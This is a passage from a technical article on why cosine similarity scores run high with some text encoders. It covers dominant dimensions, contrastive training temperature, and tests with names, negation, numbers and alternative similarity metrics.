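The cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so we can calculate how much each coordinate contributes to the average cosine between random tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, did this for BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet with 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. If all 768 coordinates contributed equally, each would supply 0.13 percent of the average. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, where the average cosines were 0.887 and 0.981, one coordinate supplied at least 99 percent. The cone in these models therefore runs along one or a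 few axes and is not a general property of the space.

Timkey and van Schijndel call these coordinates rogue dimensions. They saw that a large but constant coordinate would raise every cosine without affecting the differences between pairs, like the constant √3 in the example above, so they tested for this as well. They deleted the coordinates that contributed most and calculated how much of the variation in the original cosines the remaining ones could account for. The percentages for each model's last layer are:

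| Model | One coordinate deleted | Three deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82 | 23 |
| RoBERTa | 57 | 30 |
| BERT | 21 | 21 |
| XLNet | 3 | 2 |
| Word2Vec (no layers) | 99.8 | 99.3 |

In the four transformers, the coordinates that raise the baseline similarity also cause most of the differences in similarity between pairs. This is not true of every encoder, as the figures for multilingual-E5-large show.

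The purpose of the dominant dimensions is less clear. Timkey and van Schijndel set individual coordinates to zero and recorded how much the model's word predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity did not have a correspondingly large effect on the predictions, though the mismatch was milder in BERT. These coordinates were strongly associated with punctuation and with a token's position in the text, which evaluators don't want a similarity score to reflect. But according to Parupudi, Kovaleva and colleagues found in 2021 that removing outlier dimensions damages BERT, and Puccetti and colleagues linked these dimensions to token frequency in 2022.

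Larger models also have single coordinates with very large values. Parupudi identifies these with the "massive activations" that Sun and colleagues described in 2024, which have values in the thousands. Whole vectors can also be unusually long. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that in GPT-2 the first token's vector suddenly becomes far longer than the others, at layer 2 of the small model, layer 3 of the medium one and layers 7 to 13 of the largest. The vector shrinks back towards its original length in the final layers, and the growth disappears in versions of the model without layer normalization. An embedding that averages the token vectors of a middle layer would consist largely of this one vector, which represents the start of the text and little of its content.

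### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

Rare words don't seem to be the whole explanation, because models without rare tokens can also be anisotropic. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested models that read characters or bytes instead of words. All of them had a high average cosine in at least one layer, and those that also predict characters or bytes seemed to have the highest. Speech transformers had an average cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer. Most image transformers were anisotropic in at least one layer, but MiT was not, and ViT was only slightly so. Most convolutional networks, an alternative to transformers for images, were isotropic.

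Godey and colleagues attribute the similarity in direction to self-attention, the operation through which tokens use information from one another. Each token produces a query vector and a key vector, and the weight one token gives another depends on the dot product of the first token's query and the second token's key. When these products differ widely, attention is sharp, meaning that it concentrates on a few tokens. In an untrained transformer block, the outputs had a slightly higher average cosine than the inputs, and adding a large shared offset to the inputs made attention sharper. As a BERT-type model trained, attention sharpened while the average query and the average key became aligned, pointing in the same direction in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last. On this account, the vectors come to share a direction as a by-product of training, which favours sharp attention.

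The experiment on the untrained block shows that an offset can sharpen attention. The evidence that training works in the other direction is weaker because it comes from a single run in which the two trends coincide.

The average cosine between vectors always equals the squared length of the average of their unit vectors, so it can't be high without a shared direction. Godey and colleagues conclude that a shared drift does not account for the anisotropy in some models, including the speech models HuBERT and Whisper-base, because they found no significant correlation across layers between the average cosine and the length of the average vector. But they used the vectors at their original lengths, which vary between layers, and this can hide the relationship.

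*Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) reports that the large Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces because training tunes their final layer normalization to produce them. It also reports that anisotropic models do not develop as earlier theories had predicted. The isotropy may not extend to the whole Pythia family, because Parupudi found an average similarity of 0.580 between random texts when using the last token's vector from Pythia-410M.

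The counterexample shows that transformers do not always produce anisotropic output. Attention may still tend to create a shared direction, because the learned offset in a final layer normalization could cancel a direction that the earlier layers had built up. Either way, an evaluator has to measure the floor for each encoder.

Training settings also matter, as well as architecture. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) examines effective rank, an estimate of how many directions a set of vectors uses. Larger batches (more training examples per step) consistently raised it, while weaker weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero, lowered it substantially. Neither change had a reliable effect on performance. Two transformers with the same design and similar abilities can therefore have sets of vectors with quite different shapes.

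### Even clusters in an uneven space

A set of vectors can be spread unevenly overall but fairly evenly within each of its parts. *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) found that the contextual vectors of models such as BERT form isolated clusters, and argued that isotropy does exist when the space is viewed as clusters. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (Ding, Martinkus and colleagues, 2021) describes this finding as local isotropy.

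Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy*, only partly confirmed the earlier finding that vectors are isotropic within clusters. They sorted the vectors into clusters and subtracted each cluster's average. BERT and RoBERTa became almost isotropic, while GPT-2 remained far from it. They suspect that their GPT-2 result differs because the earlier work measured isotropy with cosine. This is plausible, because subtracting the average brings the mean cosine close to 0 even when a single coordinate accounts for 41 percent of the variance. The local result seems robust for encoders, at least. *Shape of Learning*, a summary of work from 2024 by the research institute AIRI, states that encoders' vectors stay locally isotropic "almost always and everywhere".

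An even spread within clusters does not lower an ordinary similarity score, because the cosine measures angles from the origin, not from the centre of a cluster. However, clusters do affect the choice of texts for measuring the floor. If all the answers in an evaluation concern network equipment, for example, their vectors probably lie closer together than those of random sentences, which makes their average vector longer and their floor higher.

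Vector similarity may depend on a text's source as well as its topic. Yusupov and colleagues had eight language models rewrite 1,000 film reviews each, then passed the originals and rewrites through other models. Token vectors within a text generally pointed in more similar directions when a language model had written it. The study compared token vectors rather than vectors for whole texts, so it doesn't establish that machine-written answers have a higher baseline similarity, but it is a reason not to measure that baseline on human text alone.

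### Llama models that read in both directions

Many recent encoders started out as language models in which a token can draw only on earlier tokens. Developers often remove this restriction, which gives the model bidirectional attention. BERT has had bidirectional attention from the start, and its vectors for random words are less similar to each other than GPT-2's, so removing the restriction might reduce anisotropy.

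Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, also expected bidirectional attention to make the vectors point in less similar directions, but found the opposite. They compared versions of Sheared-Llama-1.3B, a cut-down Llama model, by taking 1,000 random samples from the vectors of words in context and averaging the cosines at each layer. After the switch to bidirectional attention, with some extra training to adapt the model, the average was higher in every layer. (In one sentence of the conclusion, they write that the change increased isotropy, but this contradicts their measurements and introduction.) In all the Llama versions, the average peaked sharply at the second layer and was stable in the middle layers, and in most of them it rose again towards the end.

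Two more Llama versions had contrastive training, which moves the vectors of matching texts closer together and those of other texts further apart. In the version trained on matching pairs without human labels, the average cosine fell in the later layers and ended lower than in any other version. The version trained on labelled pairs had the highest average cosine.

That most anisotropic version also generally did best when Feng and colleagues trained small classifiers on the vectors to recognise properties such as whether a noun refers to something animate. A classifier can learn to ignore a direction that all the vectors share and give weight to small differences. The cosine is a fixed formula and can't adjust in this way, so almost every pair of words can get a high score even when the vectors contain plenty of information about meaning.

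## Why do unrelated texts still score high with encoders trained for similarity?

Some encoders trained contrastively give unrelated texts scores near 0, but others still score them high. Contrastive training pushes the vectors of unrelated texts apart, but it has little further effect once the matching text reliably scores higher than the others, which can happen while every score is still high. The encoder also learns to rely on whatever features identify the matching text, including names and shared words. A wrong answer about the right topic often has the same features, so it can score high too.

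### The contrastive loss

In *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) describe how they trained E5, the English encoder family behind multilingual-E5-large. They collected pairs of related texts from the web, such as questions and their upvoted answers, and kept about 270 million pairs after filtering. In each training step, the encoder embeds a batch of 32,768 pairs. It is trained to pick out the passage paired with each query, such as a question, from all the passages in the batch.

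Training adjusts the encoder to reduce a number called the loss. E5 uses a loss called InfoNCE, which for one query is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{p})/\tau}}{e^{\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{p})/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{n}_j)/\tau}}$$

Here **q** is the query's vector, **p** is the vector of the matching passage, and **n**₁ to **n**ₘ are the vectors of the *M* negatives, which are passages from other pairs. The formula divides each cosine by τ, the temperature, and the exponential turns the result into a positive weight. The fraction is the matching passage's share of the total weight, which we can read as the probability of choosing that passage. The loss is 0 when this probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls.

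The loss formula depends only on the differences between cosines, so it sets no target for any single one. *UniCLIP* (2022), a study of encoders for images and text, notes that a constant added to every similarity cancels out of this loss. A match at 0.95 among negatives at 0.75 therefore has the same loss as a match at 0.30 among negatives at 0.10. In a discussion of gte-large titled *Cosine Similarity is always HIGH*, one user expected a score of 0.79 for unrelated texts to cause a large correction during training. It would if the target for such texts were 0, but this loss has no such target.

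### An even spread in theory

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, worked out what this loss favours when the number of negatives is very large. For an encoder *f* that produces vectors of length 1, they proved that

$$\lim_{M\to\infty}(L-\log M)=-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[f(x)\cdot f(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{x^-}\,e^{f(x^-)\cdot f(x)/\tau}\Big]$$

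where *L* is now the average loss, *x* and *y* are a matching pair, and *x*⁻ is a random text. The first term is smallest when matching texts have identical vectors, a property that Wang and Isola call alignment. The second is smallest when the vectors are spread evenly over the sphere, which they call uniformity and which would bring the floor to 0.

The theorem holds at every temperature, however low, but it describes the best possible encoder. Wang and Isola point out that a perfectly even spread is not always achievable. With a finite dataset, it is incompatible with perfect alignment, which would give all variants of an item the same vector. The theorem also doesn't establish how close training gets to the minimum.

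*SimCSE* (2021), a study of contrastive sentence encoders, used this result to argue that contrastive training should reduce anisotropy. *KaLM* (2024) proved that the second term, multiplied by the temperature τ, is in effect an upper limit on the average cosine between different texts. At a low temperature, however, this limit guarantees very little. In a collection of *N* texts, the inner average includes each text's cosine with itself, which is 1, so the limit is at least 1 − τ ln *N*. For 270 million texts and a temperature of 0.01, that is 0.81, so the proof allows unrelated texts to have an average cosine of 0.8.

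### Why a low temperature allows high scores

E5's temperature is 0.01. To see the effect, suppose that all the negatives have the same cosine with the query and that the match's cosine is higher by a gap *g*. The loss then becomes log(1 + *M*e^(−*g*/τ)). With the 32,767 negatives in an E5 batch, we can calculate how large the gap must be to give the match a probability of 99 percent:

| Temperature | Gap needed | Cosines that would be enough |
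|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.15 | match 0.90, negatives 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | match 0.80, negatives 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 3.00 | none, because the largest possible gap is 2 |

At a temperature of 0.01, a gap of 0.2 between positive and negative similarities brings the loss down to about 0.00007. Pushing the negatives from 0.75 down to 0 could reduce the loss only by that amount, so training hardly moves them further. E5-base was also initialized from BERT, whose vectors share a direction before contrastive training. A low temperature lets the encoder create the necessary gap without removing that direction.

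E5's developer, who posts as intfloat, attributes the encoder's high scores to the low temperature used in training. In *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*, a discussion karmiq started, "cat" had a cosine of 0.90 with "mouse" and 0.87 with "clock" using multilingual-e5-base, compared with 0.31 and 0.04 using a multilingual MiniLM encoder from the Sentence Transformers family. The developer replied that Sentence Transformers use a default temperature of 0.05, and that lowering it squeezes the scores into a narrow range but improved ranking in preliminary experiments. The two encoders also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of temperature.

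The documentation of another encoder family, *bge base en*, also attributes scores between about 0.6 and 1 to a temperature of 0.01. It recommends version 1.5, which reduces the problem. If Parupudi measured that version, this may be why random pairs averaged only 0.308 with BGE-large.

A small experiment changed the temperature while keeping the same starting model. Khreis, Nasr and Hilal (2026), in *Isotropy-Optimized Contrastive Learning for Semantic Course Recommendation*, trained BERT to match students' statements of interest with 512 engineering courses. They then measured the cosines between random pairs of courses, and the hit rate, which shows how often a suitable course appeared among the top recommendations:

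| | BERT before training | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine of random pairs | 0.818 | 0.016 | 0.115 | 0.469 |
| Standard deviation | 0.054 | 0.271 | 0.19 | 0.135 |
| Hit rate | 0.033 | 0.833 | 0.917 | 0.925 |

Lowering the temperature from 0.05 to 0.01 quadrupled the floor without harming the recommendations, as the two hit rates differ by only one of 120 test statements. The floor reached 0.469 even though Khreis and colleagues had added a loss term that favours an average vector of zero. This is one small dataset on one subject, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

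In larger experiments, Dinu, Barrett and colleagues (2025) trained text encoders at temperatures from 0.04 to 0.4 and found no steady relationship between temperature and how evenly the vectors spread (*Effective Post-Training Embedding Compression via Temperature Control in Contrastive Training*). They could not train strong models below 0.04, so the study does not cover E5's setting. They also cite *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020), which found that lower temperatures spread vectors more evenly. That seems to contradict the explanation above.

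The mathematics leaves room for both outcomes. As Dinu and colleagues explain, when the temperature approaches 0 the loss depends only on the negative closest to the query:

$$\max\big[\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{n}_{\text{nearest}})-\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{p}),\ 0\big]$$

This is 0 once the match scores higher than its nearest rival, however high or low both scores are. A low temperature therefore pushes close neighbours apart strongly but does little to separate distant pairs. Random pairs are mostly distant, so their average score can end up high or low depending on the starting model, the data and the choice of negatives. E5-Mistral, another contrastively trained encoder, has a floor of 0.406 in Parupudi's measurements.

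Developers still have a good reason to choose low temperatures. In the experiments by Dinu and colleagues, search results got steadily worse as the temperature rose, although the grouping of texts by topic improved. A temperature learned during training may also end up low. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) reports that the temperature of CLIP, an image and text encoder, started at 0.07 and converged to 0.01.

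### Are the cosines arbitrary?

A more radical criticism is that the cosine between learned vectors may have no definite meaning. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved this for certain linear models of the kind used to recommend films. Such a model gives each user and item a vector and predicts the user's interest in the item from the dot product of the two.

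Multiplying one coordinate of every item vector by 3 and dividing the same coordinate of every user vector by 3 leaves the dot products between users and items unchanged, and so the predictions too. For example, a user with the vector (2, 1) has dot products of 3 and 1 with the items (1, 1) and (1, −1). After the rescaling, the user's vector is (2/3, 1) and the items are (3, 1) and (3, −1). The dot products are still 3 and 1, but the cosine between the two items has risen from 0 to 0.8.

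The choice of regularization, a penalty that discourages large parameters, determines whether training can rule out such rescalings. Steck and colleagues compared two common penalties. One applies only to the product of the two learned matrices, which rescaling leaves unchanged, so every rescaled version is an equally good solution. If the model has as many dimensions as there are items, one of these rescalings gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0. The other penalty applies to the user and item vectors separately and leads to unique cosines, although Steck and colleagues leave open whether these are the best measure of similarity.

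Steck and colleagues expect their warning about cosine similarity to extend to deep networks, because different layers may have different penalties, but they did not test a text encoder. Their proof does not apply to encoders such as E5, because the contrastive loss is computed from the cosines themselves. Stretching a coordinate changes those cosines and usually changes the loss. Training on cosine similarity is one of the remedies Steck and colleagues propose.

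The argument is more relevant to models such as GPT-2, which learn to predict words from dot products between hidden states and word vectors. If the model's design allows the two sets of vectors to vary separately, a change of scale in one can in principle offset a change in the other. In contrastive encoders, training leaves mainly the general level of the scores loosely determined, and an evaluator can measure that level.

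### Names and plots

An encoder trained with a contrastive loss can use any features that help it find the match. Since most negatives in a batch are passages about something else, topic, names and distinctive words are usually enough to identify the match. Wang and colleagues did include contradictory sentences as negatives in a second stage of E5's training, but that stage was far smaller than the first. The encoder may therefore have had little training in telling a correct statement from an incorrect one about the same subject. This explanation is plausible, but the tests below show only the outcome of training, not its cause.

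Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, begin with three very short stories. In the first, Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. The second tells the same story about Jelani in slightly different words. In the third, Alejandro hunts the injured bird and eats it. Eighteen of nineteen encoders, all except Google's, gave the first story a higher cosine with the third than with the second. The difference was small for all-mpnet-base-v2 (0.778 against 0.755) but large for multi-qa-distilbert-cos-v1 (0.907 against 0.579).

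The names are not the only difference, however. The third story also repeats the phrase "the injured bird", which the second replaces with a synonym. Manchanda and Shivaswamy therefore ran a better-controlled test on summaries of films and books. They made 20 versions of each summary by replacing the names of people and countries at random, then averaged the cosines between all 190 pairs of versions. The plot and the rest of the wording stayed the same. The averages for films included:

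| Encoder | Mean cosine between versions |
|---|---|
| msmarco-distilbert-cos-v5 | 0.681 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.774 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.779 |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.923 |
| gte-base | 0.950 |

E5 and GTE compress their scores into a narrow range, which may be why they appear much less sensitive to names. With all-mpnet-base, where unrelated texts score 0.016, changing the names lowers the score by about 23 percent of the distance between a perfect match and an unrelated text. With e5-base-v2, the score drops from 1 to 0.923. If unrelated texts average 0.7 with that encoder, the drop is about 26 percent of that distance, so the two encoders may be about equally sensitive.

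Manchanda and Shivaswamy suggest removing names before computing the embeddings. This makes sense when comparing plots or themes. For factual questions, it would often remove the answer, and a wrong name should lower the score.

### Opposite meanings

Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues (2025), in *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures*, tested controlled changes of meaning. They took short descriptions of programming tasks from the website Stack Overflow and altered them automatically, for instance by substituting synonyms, adding or removing a negation, or substituting antonyms. They kept the 1,563 descriptions for which every alteration succeeded. For comparison, they also paired unrelated descriptions and asked language models to rate the similarity of the same texts. The average scores were:

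| Metric | Synonyms | Negation | Antonyms | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| BERTScore | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Rating by GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The last column shows scores for off-topic text, and the negation and antonym columns show scores for wrong text on the same topic. all-mpnet-base-v2 handles off-topic text far better than BERTScore, scoring it 0.03 against 0.82. But both metrics score a negated description higher than one with synonyms, by 0.05 and 0.03 respectively. Low scores for off-topic text help an evaluator recognise an answer about the wrong subject, but here they did not help identify an answer with the opposite meaning. Lowering all the scores while preserving their order could not correct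 this, because the negated text would still score higher.

Word overlap probably accounts for much of the result. Adding a negation changes very few words, while substituting synonyms can change many. BLEU, which measures word overlap, gave the negated descriptions 0.79 and the synonym versions 0.44. The test therefore doesn't show how an encoder would treat negations and paraphrases that changed the same number of words. But evaluators face this unequal comparison in practice, since a wrong answer may copy the reference almost exactly and a correct one may be worded quite differently.

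Nikiema and colleagues also report that Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors, improves on cosine by 24 to 66 percent for program code, but their figures don't support using it to detect wrong text on the same topic. With the encoder CodeBERT, programs altered to behave differently scored 0.999 by cosine, while rewritten programs that behaved the same scored 0.998. With a score based on Euclidean distance, the altered programs still scored higher, at 0.758 against 0.688. Programs for entirely different problems fell from 0.966 to 0.331, so the switch made off-topic programs much easier to recognise.

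### Numbers as strings

Physical measurements can test encoders objectively, because 2 metres is closer to 2.5 metres than to 7 metres. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 encoders on lengths, masses, volumes and times. For each measurement, it checked whether the cosines ranked the others by their true distance from it. The average Kendall correlation was 0.36, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. This means the encoders put 68 percent of pairs in the right order on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best encoder, multilingual-e5-large-instruct, had a correlation of 0.50.

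Some errors reflected how the numbers were written more than their values. The two encoders that Opitz and Michail examined most closely, all-mpnet-base-v2 and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, scored 2.5 metres as more similar to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres. To test this pattern, they took 50 random whole numbers and 50 random decimals between −1000 and 1000 and compared the cosines with numerical distance and with edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one string into the other, counted in characters and in tokens. For 19 of the 24 encoders, at least one of the edit distances matched the cosines better than numerical distance did. The difference was largest for EmbeddingGemma, with a correlation of 0.52 for edit distance and 0.03 for numerical distance. For all-mpnet-base-v2 it was slight, at 0.28 and 0.26.

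These errors have little to do with the floor. The correlation with true physical distance was 0.43 for all-mpnet-base-v2 and 0.39 for multilingual-e5-large, even though the second model's floor is far higher.

Opitz and Michail also checked whether the embeddings contain the right information but the cosine fails to use it. They fitted a linear model with a separate weight for each coordinate and tested it on held-out measurements. The average correlation rose only from 0.33 to 0.36. Some encoders improved much more, such as e5-large-v2, which went from 0.36 to 0.48, while EmbeddingGemma got worse. Reweighting did not bring any encoder above 0.52, though a more flexible model might extract more information.

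## When does anisotropy change which text scores higher?

Anisotropy changes how texts rank when a shared direction or dominant dimension raises some texts' scores more than others'. If it raises every score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. Some encoders with a floor near 0.7 therefore rank texts very well, and some with a lower floor rank them badly.

### The case for ignoring the floor

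Developers of encoders with high floors often reply that the floor does no harm because only the order of the scores matters. *E5-large*, the Hugging Face documentation page for one such encoder, says that "this should not be an issue" for search and similarity tasks. In GiliGold's thread, the developer adds that even a small gap between relevant and irrelevant pairs is enough.

The argument is correct when anisotropy adds a constant to every score, or changes the scores by any other strictly increasing function. E5-base is an example, since its scores are inflated but well ordered.

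But a shared direction does not always add a constant. Let *a* be the cosine between a text's vector and the shared direction, and let *r* be the cosine between what remains of two vectors after removing that direction. For a reference **u** and a candidate **v**,

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})=a_u a_v+\sqrt{1-a_u^2}\,\sqrt{1-a_v^2}\;r$$

If all candidates have the same *a*, the one with the highest *r* scores highest. This is the case the developers have in mind. If *a* varies, the first term raises the score of a candidate close to the shared direction, whatever its content.

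Suppose the reference has *a* = 0.87, the typical value for an encoder with a floor of 0.75. The first candidate has *a* = 0.95 and *r* = 0, so it has nothing in common with the reference apart from the shared direction. The second has *a* = 0.75 and *r* = 0.3. The first scores 0.83 and the second 0.75.

A related problem is hubness, where some texts, called hubs, appear among the nearest neighbours of many others. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) cites earlier work in which points near the average of the data tended to become hubs, or points near a cluster's average when the data formed several clusters. In an evaluation, a vague answer that would suit many questions might score higher for the same reason. Evaluators can check for this by computing each output's cosine similarity with the average vector and seeing how much it varies across outputs.

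### Three vectors

A dominant coordinate can reverse an order completely. Take a reference with the vector (5, 1, 0) and two candidates, A = (5, 0, 1) and B = (1, 1, 0). B has the same second coordinate as the reference, and A does not. Splitting each cosine into the contributions of its coordinates gives:

| | Cosine with the reference | From the first coordinate | From the other two | Cosine without the first coordinate |
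|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 1 |

A scores higher because its first coordinate is large, like the reference's. Without that coordinate, the reference and B are both (1, 0) and A is (0, 1), so B's similarity to the reference is 1 and A's is 0.

Whether the original order is a mistake depends on what the first coordinate encodes. If it reflects punctuation or a token's position, as Timkey and van Schijndel found for several dominant dimensions, B should score higher. If it encodes the topic, and the evaluator wants to know whether an answer is on topic, it is reasonable for A to score higher.

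Other ways of comparing the same vectors give the large coordinate less influence. Ranking the coordinates within each vector and correlating the ranks gives 0.50 for A and 0.87 for B. Canberra distance, which divides the absolute difference in each coordinate by the sum of the two absolute values and sums the results, also favors B, with a distance from the reference of 0.67 against 2 for A. Manhattan distance, the sum of absolute differences, doesn't reduce the large coordinate's influence enough and still puts A closer, at 2 against 4 for B.

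### Nineteen encoders and nineteen metrics

Parupudi tested whether such alternatives order real texts better than cosine does. The study combined nineteen encoders with nineteen metrics that need no fitting, including the three above, Euclidean distance and the raw dot product. The correct answers came from seven datasets. Three contain human ratings of similarity, two contain yes-or-no labels for paraphrases, and two are about inference. For the inference datasets, Parupudi counted a pair as similar if the first sentence implies the second. Parupudi measured success by Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they agree perfectly.

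Parupudi divided the encoders by the share of variance in their top coordinate. Nine had a share above 0.01, which Parupudi calls crowded, and ten had a smaller one, which counts as well spread. The gain in the table is the improvement over cosine from the best of five alternatives, chosen separately for each encoder and dataset:

| Dataset | Crowded: cosine | Crowded: gain | Well spread: cosine | Well spread: gain |
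|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (similarity) | 0.479 | 0.087 | 0.857 | 0.000 |
| SICK-R (similarity) | 0.500 | 0.042 | 0.774 | 0.002 |
| STS16 (similarity) | 0.510 | 0.064 | 0.810 | 0.001 |
| Quora (paraphrase) | 0.396 | 0.043 | 0.593 | 0.000 |
| PAWS (paraphrase) | 0.142 | 0.030 | 0.236 | 0.000 |
| SNLI (inference) | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.458 | 0.002 |
| MultiNLI (inference) | 0.153 | 0.053 | 0.489 | −0.001 |

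On average, the best alternative to cosine gained 0.055 with the crowded encoders and 0.001 with the well-spread ones. Choosing the best of several metrics after seeing the results inflates the gain, but this explains little of the difference, because the rank-based metric alone gained 0.053 with the crowded encoders. Canberra distance gained 0.051 and Manhattan distance only 0.028. Euclidean distance was slightly worse than cosine, and the raw dot product was worse by 0.152.

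The alternative metrics only partly make up for a crowded encoder. Cosine averaged 0.324 with crowded encoders and 0.602 with the others, so a gain of 0.055 closes only a fifth of the gap. Well-spread encoders can also rank texts poorly. On PAWS, which tests paraphrase detection with scrambled words, they reached only 0.236, and no other metric helped.

The top coordinate's share of variance predicted how much the alternatives would gain over cosine, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across the nineteen encoders. The linear correlation was 0.95, or 0.91 without GPT-2, an extreme case. The floor, which is the average cosine of random pairs, predicted the gain less well, with a linear correlation of 0.69. Cosine did as well as any alternative for the two E5-large encoders, which have high floors but no dominant coordinate. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has a lower floor but a dominant coordinate, the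 best alternative gained 0.067. Parupudi does not insist on this exact measure, because its lead over broader measures of anisotropy is smaller by rank correlation.

Model size doesn't explain the difference, because the alternatives gained only 0.004 with SFR-Embedding-Mistral, which is as large as Qwen2.5-7B. Scaling all vectors to length 1 left the average gain almost unchanged, so the advantage of the alternatives doesn't come from the vector lengths that cosine discards.

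Training is a more plausible explanation, because nearly all the well-spread encoders had contrastive training and nearly all the crowded ones did not. Two encoders break the pattern:

| Encoder | Contrastive training | Floor | Top coordinate's share | Do alternatives help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5-Mistral | yes | 0.406 | 0.026 | yes |
| Multilingual BERT | no | 0.445 | 0.005 | no |

In both cases the result follows the spread of the variance, not the type of training. Multilingual BERT even has the higher floor of the two. Two exceptions are weak evidence on their own, but the top coordinate's share of the variance also predicted the gain within the crowded group (rank correlation 0.88).

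There is still some doubt about whether crowding or poor embeddings in general cause the problem. Cosine does badly with most of the crowded encoders, and only one well-spread encoder in the study does badly with it. Parupudi therefore relied on an experiment and on a statistical adjustment for cosine's quality, which barely weakened the link between crowding and gain.

### Removing the strongest directions

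If a few strong directions distort cosine, removing them should help. Parupudi removed the directions of greatest variance from each encoder's vectors and repeated the comparison. These directions may combine many coordinates, so the test does not depend on how the encoder happens to arrange its axes. For the crowded encoders, the averages were:

| Directions removed | Cosine's correlation with the correct answers | Reduction in the alternatives' advantage |
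|---|---|---|
| none | 0.324 | – |
| 1 strongest | 0.364 | 38 percent |
| 10 strongest | 0.417 | 87 percent |
| 10 random | – | 10 percent |

For GPT-2, removing the ten strongest directions cut the alternatives' advantage from 0.148 to 0.016. Removing ten random directions as a control gave an advantage of 0.21, so the drop does not come just from having ten fewer dimensions.

Removing the ten strongest directions from the well-spread encoders' embeddings made cosine slightly worse, by 0.014 on average, so those directions evidently carry useful information.

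Parupudi does not call the test a clean causal proof, because removing a direction also removes everything else that the encoder stores there. The caution is justified, although the random control makes a coincidence unlikely. Cosine improved from 0.324 to 0.417 in the test, about a third of the way to the well-spread encoders' 0.602. Most of their advantage must therefore come from something other than less crowding, presumably better training for the task.

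Parupudi ranked pairs in which both texts vary, whereas an evaluator often compares two outputs with the same reference. The reference's position along the shared direction is then the same in both comparisons, but the outputs' positions can still differ.

### When a strong direction helps

Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023) found that anisotropy need not harm text clustering, the automatic sorting of texts into groups such as topics. Mickus and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, put that result more strongly, saying that high anisotropy produced high-quality clusters.

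Mickus and Attieh argue mathematically that a set of vectors can't both form good clusters and be evenly spread. Good clusters have short distances within each group and long distances between groups, but they argue that an even spread, as IsoScore measures it, requires long distances between all points.

This argument does not hold in general. IsoScore does not depend on the total amount of variance, so the points need not all be far apart. Three tight clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle are completely separate, yet have equal variance in every direction of the plane. The conflict does arise for most text embeddings, because they have far more dimensions than there are topics. The centres of 20 clusters can differ along at most 19 directions, so if the clusters are tight, nearly all the variance in a 768-dimensional space falls in those 19.

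Mickus and Attieh adjusted existing embeddings directly so that a simple classifier could assign the right labels, such as positive or negative sentiment. On all four tasks, the vectors formed clearer clusters and became less isotropic as the adjustment went on. The correlation between cluster clarity and isotropy ranged from −0.81 to −0.98.

A dominant direction that separates medical texts from legal ones is useful for clustering documents, but much less useful for ranking two medical answers by closeness to the reference. Both answers lie on the same side, and small differences along that direction can outweigh differences in content. Mickus and Attieh note that the tasks for which other researchers found isotropy helpful, such as sentence similarity and search, mostly require graded rankings. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) also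 concludes that the best level of isotropy may depend on the task.

An evaluator who only wants to detect off-topic answers may lose little by using an anisotropic encoder if the dominant direction reflects the topic.

### Frequent words

The distortion can also vary from word to word. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found that BERT's cosines understate the similarity of common words. They used about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word, which has the same meaning in some pairs (avoiding the company of gamblers and avoiding a ball) and different meanings in others (carrying camping gear and sound carrying over water).

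The cosine between the two uses of a word fell as the word's frequency in BERT's training data rose, both among pairs with the same meaning and among pairs with different meanings. Frequency explained about 13 percent of the variation in each group. Common words tend to have more dictionary senses, but the effect remained after Zhou and colleagues controlled for the number of senses.

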